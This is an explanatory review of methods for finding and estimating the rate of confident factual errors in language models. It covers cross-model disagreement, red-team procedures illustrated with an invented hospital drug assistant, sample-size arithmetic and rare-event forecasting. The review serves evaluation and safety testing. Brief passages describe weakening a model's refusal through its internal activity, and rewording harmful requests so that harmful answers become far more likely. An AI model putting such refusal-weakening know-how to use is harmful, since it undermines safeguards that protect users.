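Neither study tested a frontier model. The largest model tested was Gemma-2-27B, whose certainty in its errors was similar to or slightly higher than that of the 9B version. The 9% to 43% range therefore describes small models from 2024, and the figures for newer systems could be higher or lower.

### Why asking again doesn't help

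When token probabilities are hidden, people usually measure how often repeated answers agree instead. This catches guesses but misses mistakes the model makes consistently. If a model has a 98% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, about 49 of 50 attempts will give that answer. More attempts would make the estimate of that 98% more precise, but they wouldn't show that the answer is wrong.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's answer is wrong even though the model gives it consistently. Students on a graduate course collected 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often, and only 36% of the answers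 that reached it were wrong.

A newer model showed the same weakness in a small follow-up with 48 questions and ten answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some answers may have been wrongly marked as errors, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled. The models may also have lacked the knowledge these questions require, so the results don't show that frontier models make the kind of error Simhi and colleagues found, in which a model answers wrongly despite having the knowledge to answer correctly.

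Changing the question reveals more than repeating it. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of 48 questions, so part of the model's apparent confidence came from the position of an option in the list.

### Comparing different models

Another way to expose a settled mistake is to put the question to other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a score. A program rates how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for identical answers, and the method calculates three quantities:

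self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and other models' answers

extra uncertainty = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1912 every time it is asked. Of four other models, one also gives 1912 and the rest give 1908, 1915 and 1921. If different years count as completely dissimilar, self-disagreement is 0 but total uncertainty is 0.75, so the answer deserves a check. Total uncertainty is the sum of self-disagreement and extra uncertainty, but self-disagreement cancels out, so the total measures how far a model's answers differ from those of its peers.

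Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. Both approaches used ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the wrong ones had clearly higher extra uncertainty than the right ones. Averaged over the models, total uncertainty was better than self-disagreement at ranking right answers above wrong ones on every task. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

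The practical gains were smaller. On HotpotQA, accuracy after leaving out the least certain fifth of answers was 69.2% using total uncertainty and 66.2% using self-disagreement. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement is therefore better used to decide which answers to check first than to declare an answer wrong. It also suits questions with a single right answer, because two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot and the method would treat that difference as uncertainty.

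A second model can also help find errors without writing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is according to the second. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this measure identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

### When models share an error

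Comparing a model's answer with other models' answers fails to reveal a mistake when the other models make it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often than they would by chance. The tendency is stronger between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

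That benchmark also shows why a search shouldn't rely on a majority vote. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about 90% of those the majority got wrong. A single dissenting answer is therefore a reason to check, even if the other 14 models agree.

Sometimes no model answers a question correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They all got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong, as well as the same 12.7% of GPQA questions when they had to answer without options. Comparing the models' answers could still flag some of these failures, because models that are all wrong don't necessarily give the same wrong answer.

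True-or-false claims offer no such variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the shared rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, the share both accept is 4.2%. Replacing the second model with a less similar one might cut the correlation to 0.26 and the share to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the second model's error rate would lower the share more, to 2.9%.

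When a second model is used to check claims, its accuracy matters at least as much as its origin. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by using probes to read verdicts from their internal states. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the shared error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Hamidieh recommends "models that are trained by different companies" in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*. That is reasonable advice for free-text answers, which can be wrong in many ways.

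Checking for contradictions can find some of the errors that two models share, without an answer key. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, one of its verdicts must be wrong. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' bias towards "yes", this test found 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It can't find the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

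### Automated searches

Two recent systems generate the test questions as well. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia. Their program starts with 40 random paragraphs and has GPT-4o write questions about each. If the tested model gets more than half the questions on a paragraph wrong, the program looks for similar paragraphs and asks about those next.

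The eight tested models got 38% of the resulting questions wrong on average, compared with 30% for an earlier method. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against their source paragraphs and found every reference answer correct. But the search did not record the models' confidence, so it may have found many errors that users would have checked anyway. A developer could adapt it by searching only near confident errors.

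In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had one model write questions about a passage, another answer them, and a jury of three models decide whether the answers were faithful to the passage. Questions with a false premise, such as one assuming that the Normans came from southern France, produced unfaithful answers 7.6% to 7.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% to 3.9% for questions that were merely difficult.

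The judges were the weak point. For the larger of the two tested models, the share of answers called unfaithful ranged from 0.15% to 18.7%, depending on which model was judging. Even when a jury unanimously called an answer unfaithful, GPT-4o, the reference judge, agreed only about half the time. Counts from such a jury are useful for comparing types of question, but each error it reports needs a separate check before anyone relies on it.

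### A red-team procedure

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs on which a system fails. The procedure below is a synthesis of the evidence so far. Separate studies support many of its parts, but none tested the whole sequence. In the running example, a hospital tests an assistant that answers nurses' questions from the hospital's drug guidelines. The example is invented, including all names and numbers.

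A small change to the instructions can change an answer, so the hospital first fixes the model version, the instructions and the set of documents. It then finds out when nurses stop checking answers. Because the assistant displays no confidence number, a panel of nurses rates how sure a sample of answers sounds, from 0 to 1. Usage records show that nurses open the guideline after 60% of the answers rated below 0.8 but after only 10% of those rated higher. The hospital therefore sets the threshold τ at 0.8.

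**Testers should record confidence as users see it.** The panel rates every test answer as it appears on the screen. One answer, "The maximum daily dose of Velorin is 400 mg", has no hedge and gets a confidence rating of 0.92, but the correct limit is 40 mg. Token probabilities may help testers choose what to examine, but nurses never see them.

**Generate candidates.** The testers start with 50 questions that the assistant answers correctly six times out of six, and vary each in five ways:

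| Variation | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "I'm new on this ward, sorry! How much Velorin can an adult have in 24 hours?" | 40 mg |
| False premise | "As kidney disease doesn't affect the Velorin dose, how do I divide the 40 mg?" | Kidney disease halves the limit |
| Near-identical name | "My patient is moving from Velorax to Velorin. What's the daily limit?" | 40 mg (Velorax has a limit of 400 mg) |
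| Missing document | The original question, with the Velorin page removed | The guideline isn't available |
| Conflicting documents | The original question, with an old guideline that allows 60 mg added | 40 mg, from the current guideline |

Studies by Simhi, Alotaibi and their colleagues support the first two variations. Those studies did not test the other three, which are reasonable guesses about where an assistant that relies on documents will fail.

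**Rewards should rise with confidence and severity.** Beat the Machine paid more for errors at higher confidence, and the hospital also takes harm into account. A confirmed error with confidence at or above τ earns that confidence multiplied by a severity weight of 1, 3 or 9. The Velorin error earns 0.92 × 9, or about 8.3 points, while a wrong page number at 0.95 earns 0.95. Another error of a known kind earns a tenth of the usual points, to encourage testers to look for new kinds. A search program can use the same points to choose where to look next.

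Two other models answer the same 250 questions from the same documents, and at least one disagrees with the assistant on 70. Pharmacists independently check those 70 answers, plus 30 chosen at random from the other 180 in case all three models share an error. They work from the signed guideline and rate severity without seeing the confidence ratings. They confirm 18 confident errors, 17 among the 70 and one among the 30. One error in 30 suggests, very roughly, that five more remain among the 150 unchecked answers.

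The testers group the 18 errors by what they have in common. Eleven confuse similar drug names, four come from outdated guidelines, and three have nothing obvious in common. The testers write down a possible cause for the largest group, which is that the assistant opens the wrong page when two names share their first five letters. They then test this explanation on new pairs of names, because a pattern that fits 11 known errors may not predict the next one.

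Some evidence suggests that describing errors in this way helps to fix them. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked people and GPT-3.5 to explain the confident errors of small text classifiers, suggest other possible weaknesses, and write new training examples for both. Retraining on these examples reduced confident errors by 19% on average and left accuracy about the same. About four-fifths of the errors remained, so describing an error well doesn't guarantee that retraining will fix it.

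**Retest on fresh cases.** The developer makes the assistant match the full drug name before it opens a page. The testers then ask the old and new versions 200 new questions, half about similar names that the developer hasn't seen and half about ordinary matters. The old version makes 30 errors, 14 of them confident. The new version corrects 22 of the 30 errors (73%) but only 8 of the 14 confident errors (57%), the same kind of gap that CM-Score shows. It also gets four questions wrong that the old version got right, which a retest using only questions the old version got wrong would have missed.

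## Can the rate of rare confident errors be estimated?

Finding and fixing errors, as the hospital did, doesn't show how many are left. The direct way to estimate that is to check every output in a random sample of confident ones, but for a very accurate system the sample has to be enormous.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose each confident output has a probability r of being wrong. A sample of n independent outputs then contains no errors with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%, and for large n it is very close to

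r = 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need to check about 30,000 outputs and find no errors. This would take about 1,080 hours at 130 seconds per check, the time people needed with highlighted pages in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A system that gives a million confident outputs a day could pass this test and still make 100 confident errors daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that outputs nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release because people use the models so much.

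Testers need at least 30,000 outputs to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, and that is enough only if they find no errors. If they find one, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n for a sample of n outputs, so they need roughly 47,000. A system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of producing no errors in 30,000 outputs, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. Estimating the rate takes a larger sample than putting a limit on it. For a standard error of about a tenth of the rate, testers need to find around 100 errors, which means checking about a million outputs if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

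Small tests are of little use for estimating rates this low. The largest of the eight safety benchmarks that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, and a system that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would have no failures on a test of that size 81% of the time.

The rule of three also assumes that the outputs are independent and that the checkers make no mistakes. Test questions often come from templates, and a system that gets one version right will probably get the others right. Kaur's approximate correction divides the number of outputs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 outputs provide about as much information as 15,800 independent ones. If checkers catch only 68% of errors, as they did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, testers need about 44,000 checks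 that find no errors instead of 30,000.

Software engineers face a more extreme version of this problem. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving mathematically that the program is safe on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If the proof covers all but a fraction w of cases, the sample shrinks to w times its original size. A developer could do something similar with confident errors. If a program could verify 90% of an assistant's confident answers exactly, for example by matching doses against a database, about 3,000 error-free checks of the other 10% would be enough to show an overall rate below one in 10,000.

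### Wrong answer keys

In a sample of 30,000 confident outputs, a system with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 makes about three errors. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of the questions, testers will also mark about 300 right answers as wrong. They will then count about 303 errors and estimate an error rate about 100 times too high.

Bad labels are especially common among apparent model errors, so when many models confidently contradict a label, the label is often wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs, which people have since relabelled twice. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got "wrong". These numbers imply that all 66 classifiers contradicted the original label on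 about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs, but on fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

Testers can't dismiss such cases, because some are real errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, asked several models the questions in 15 older benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions and labels explained more than half of the apparent failures. But some of the remaining failures were on surprisingly simple questions. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", and most of the models gave the wrong answer when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

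The same method would work for a sample of confident outputs. Rechecking 303 apparent errors at 130 seconds each takes about 11 hours and removes nearly all the false alarms. Rechecking can't find a mistake that the answer key shares with the model, because that answer would be marked correct and nobody would recheck it.

### Why a search doesn't give a rate

The hospital's red team found 18 confident errors with 250 questions. This shows that the assistant makes such errors and where to look for more, but it doesn't mean nurses will get a confident error in 7% of cases. The testers wrote their questions to provoke mistakes, and nurses may ask about drugs with similar names only once in a thousand questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability. A search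 can find a failure that no user will ever encounter and still miss a common one.

A sample that deliberately includes too many of some outputs can still give a rate if the testers know how likely each output was to be chosen. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of translations from Pali, a panel of language models found errors in 18.1% of 3,000 passages. The sample included extra passages that looked risky, and weighting each risk group by its share of the full collection lowered the estimate to 12.2%. The correction was much larger for major errors, which affected 28.0% of the riskiest group but an estimated 2.9% of the whole collection.

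The general formula gives each error a weight of one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (1/πᵢ)

Here N is the number of confident outputs, πᵢ is the probability that output i entered the sample, and the sum runs over the errors found. Suppose a second model disagrees with 800 of system D's 8,000 confident answers, and that these 800 contain 30 of the 40 errors. Testers check a random 400 of them, so each had a one-in-two chance of selection, and a random 400 of the other 7,200, where the chance was one in 18. If they find 15 errors in the first group and one in the second, they estimate

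15 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 48 errors, or 0.6% of confident answers.

The true error rate is 0.5%, while the unweighted rate in the sample is 2%. With this design, the estimated number of errors is typically off by about 14, compared with 19 for 800 answers chosen entirely at random. The improvement is modest because ten errors are in the group that looked safe, and each one included in the sample adds 18 to the estimate.

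Every confident output needs some chance of being selected, or the estimate will leave out errors in the outputs that can't be selected. Red-teamers usually can't apply the formula to the errors they find because nobody knows how likely they were to think of a particular question.

### Learning where to sample

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring confident errors. They counted a failure only when the majority answer from several attempts was wrong, which removes most one-off slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently. They turned school maths problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, so a program could generate about 100,000 versions of each and calculate every correct answer.

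The failures clustered strongly. In one template, 82% of the failures of the small open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In one case, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 balls as 12 instead of 24. The researchers used this clustering to choose their samples. In each of ten rounds, a program tested a batch of questions, then raised the chance of selecting names and numbers that had appeared in failures. They kept some uniform sampling so that every question could still come up, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven selection. A question ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counted a tenth as much.

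In the best case, this gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer questions. With the largest votes, the reduction for other combinations of model and template mostly ranged from none to about 17-fold. The estimates were precise enough to distinguish between models that all looked nearly perfect. On one template, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of questions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

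A narrow majority can be well below a threshold such as 0.9, so some of these failures aren't confident errors. The method also works only when errors cluster and the answers can be computed, and few questions people ask a chatbot come from a template.

### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. They measured each question's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted output. A question with a p of 0.01 may produce nothing bad when a tester asks it once. But if the highest values of p rise steadily as the test set grows, testers can use the trend to estimate what to expect from a much larger set.

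The method converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of questions with a score above ψ, then near the top

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores. For the riskiest question in n, S is 1/n, so the forecast score is

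ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

This example uses invented numbers and only two points. In a test of 1,000 questions, p is 0.01 for the riskiest question and 0.001 for the tenth riskiest, which marks the top 1 in 100. The scores are −1.53 and −1.93, so a tenfold increase in the number of questions adds 0.405 to the score. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. Extending the line gives the last three rows of the table.

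| Riskiest question in | Score ψ | Probability p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.05 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 0.26 | forecast |

No question in the test had more than a 1% chance of producing the unwanted output, but the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 questions is 13%. This forecast depends heavily on the highest probability measured in the test. If that had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast would be 4%, and if it had been 2%, the forecast would be 29%.

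These figures describe the worst question, not the overall error rate. The same line shows how many questions exceed a given level of risk. In the example, p reaches 0.5 for about one question in 47 million. This second use suits confident errors better. If confidence means the share of repeated answers that agree, a question produces a confident error when the model gives the same wrong answer at least a fraction τ of the time. Forecasting how many questions reach that threshold would give the rate of confident errors per question.

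Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. When forecasting how many questions would exceed a given level of risk, the first method was off by a factor of about six on average, and the simpler one by a factor of at least 2,000. The first method is accurate enough for a developer to know whether to expect a problem, but not to distinguish 100 errors a day from 500.

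Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the idea by training AI agents so that results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst results.

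### Estimating the risk of a single question

The forecasts need a value of p for each question, and measuring a very small p by asking repeatedly is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, speed this up with an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They change the copy's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, sample k answers from it, and correct for the change:

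estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

In this formula, h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge considers answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered copy would. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original would probably give no harmful answers and the copy would give about 50. If each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the original than under the copy, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

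Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Their experiments also show that a single answer reveals little about whether a model can respond harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered copy. They give more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

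In one experiment, Angell and colleagues tested the method on false information. They used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus, and a copy of the model altered to invent facts more often. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling, but its advantage was small because the models already invented facts fairly often.

This approach measures how often a model gives a rare answer to a given question. Many confident errors instead occur when an unusual question gets the same wrong answer nearly every time. Ordinary sampling reveals these errors immediately once somebody asks the question, but the altered copy doesn't help find that question. A false claim that appears once in 10,000 attempts isn't confident if confidence is measured by agreement between answers, though its wording may be confident. A user who receives it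 sees one unhedged answer and can't tell that the other 9,999 were different.

### Scoring the estimates

An estimate that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can persuade a developer to release a system or a user to stop checking. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss for comparing estimation methods that can take this into account. If the true rate is r and the estimate is r̂, the loss is

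r^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = r̂.

The number α controls how the loss treats estimates that are too low, and the factor in front makes a tenfold mistake cost about the same at any true rate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, which is a common result when a method finds no failures. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, with ε small enough to ignore, the losses are:

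| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (ten times too high) | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 1 in 100,000 (ten times too low) | 2.96 | 6.70 |

At 1.5 the two mistakes have the same loss, while at 2 the loss for the low estimate is nearly five times as large. The loss is zero only for the true rate, so it is proper in the same sense as the Brier and logarithmic scores.

The best method depended on α. Parulekar and Liu tested their own estimator and several earlier ones on tiny language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model would choose one particular token, which was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At α = 1.5, the new estimator did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. At α = 2, an older method did best because its estimates tended to be too high. A hospital deciding whether nurses can stop checking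 should probably prefer α = 2.

Calculating the loss requires the true rate, which here came from 4.3 billion runs per set of inputs. Even then, the rates for the rarest tokens were based on about four occurrences each. Developers can therefore use the loss to choose an estimation method on small test cases, but not to check the method's estimate for a large model in use.

### What these methods would need

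Researchers built the last three methods mainly for harmful or unlikely outputs, and nobody has shown that they can estimate the rate of confident errors in ordinary use. They would also need an automatic way to check whether answers are true, since people can't check millions of them by hand. Deciding whether a paragraph of medical advice is correct is much harder than detecting a forbidden keyword or an unlikely token.

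The judge would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If it catches a share s of real errors and wrongly flags a share f of right answers, then

share flagged = r × s + (1 − r) × f.

If 1 in 10,000 answers is a confident error (r), and the judge flags 90% of those errors (s) and 1% of correct answers (f), it flags about 1.01% of all answers. Nearly all of the flagged answers are correct. Testers who know s and f can solve for r. But if they believe f is 1.0% when it is really 1.1%, their estimate of r is too high by about 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times the true rate.

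*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines imperfect judges with a small set of human labels, which may be enough when errors are common. When errors are rare, estimating f precisely would require a huge set of human labels. Asking the same judge again does not reliably solve the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model's repeated judgments of an item tend to share the same mistake, and that models were poor at recognising hard items. One model rated all 250 items at the two lowest difficulty levels.

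A more practical approach is to have people check every answer the judge flags, about 300 in a sample of 30,000. Only the errors the judge misses would then distort the estimate. Testers could measure how many it misses by planting known errors, much as Kaur recommends testing a red-team procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones.

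Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to test most commercial systems. In addition, it needs an altered copy of the model that makes the same mistakes as the original. If the copy almost never repeats one of the original's common errors, the estimate will usually be too low, and this can't be detected from the sample.

### When users' questions shift

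All these estimates assume that people will keep asking the kinds of questions in the test. Kaur points out that without some link between the test questions and the ones people ask in use, a test that finds no errors puts no upper limit on the error rate in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues did not study changes in what people ask, but they note that people may use models in new ways as the models become more capable.

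A small shift in the questions users ask can greatly increase the number of confident errors. Suppose the hospital's assistant makes a confident error on 1 in 100,000 ordinary questions but on 1 in 100 questions about newly approved drugs. If it gives a million confident answers a day and new drugs account for 0.1% of questions, it makes about 20 confident errors daily. If their share rises to 5%, it makes about 510, although the assistant hasn't changed. Before the rise, it had a 55% chance of passing a test of 30,000 answers without an error, and testers who saw it pass would have expected at most 100 errors a day.

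Reweighting the old results to match the new mix of questions doesn't solve the problem, because the test contained only about 30 answers about new drugs. Finding no errors in 30 answers is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%, so with new drugs at 5% of questions, the upper limit for the service rises to nearly 5,000 errors a day.

When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the chance for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Of the 25 rewrites tried, this was the one most likely to get a harmful answer, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical rewording. Still, a test with one wording per question can badly misjudge the risk for users who phrase things differently.

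Developers can partly protect themselves by sampling real questions continuously and starting a new count whenever they change the model. If the hospital checks 1,000 random confident answers a day, it has a 95% chance of finding an error within six days of the shift. By then, users will have received about 3,000 errors. If the hospital spends half of those checks on questions about new drugs and weights the results accordingly, it can expect to find five errors on the first day, but it can do this only if someone has thought to treat new drugs as a separate group.
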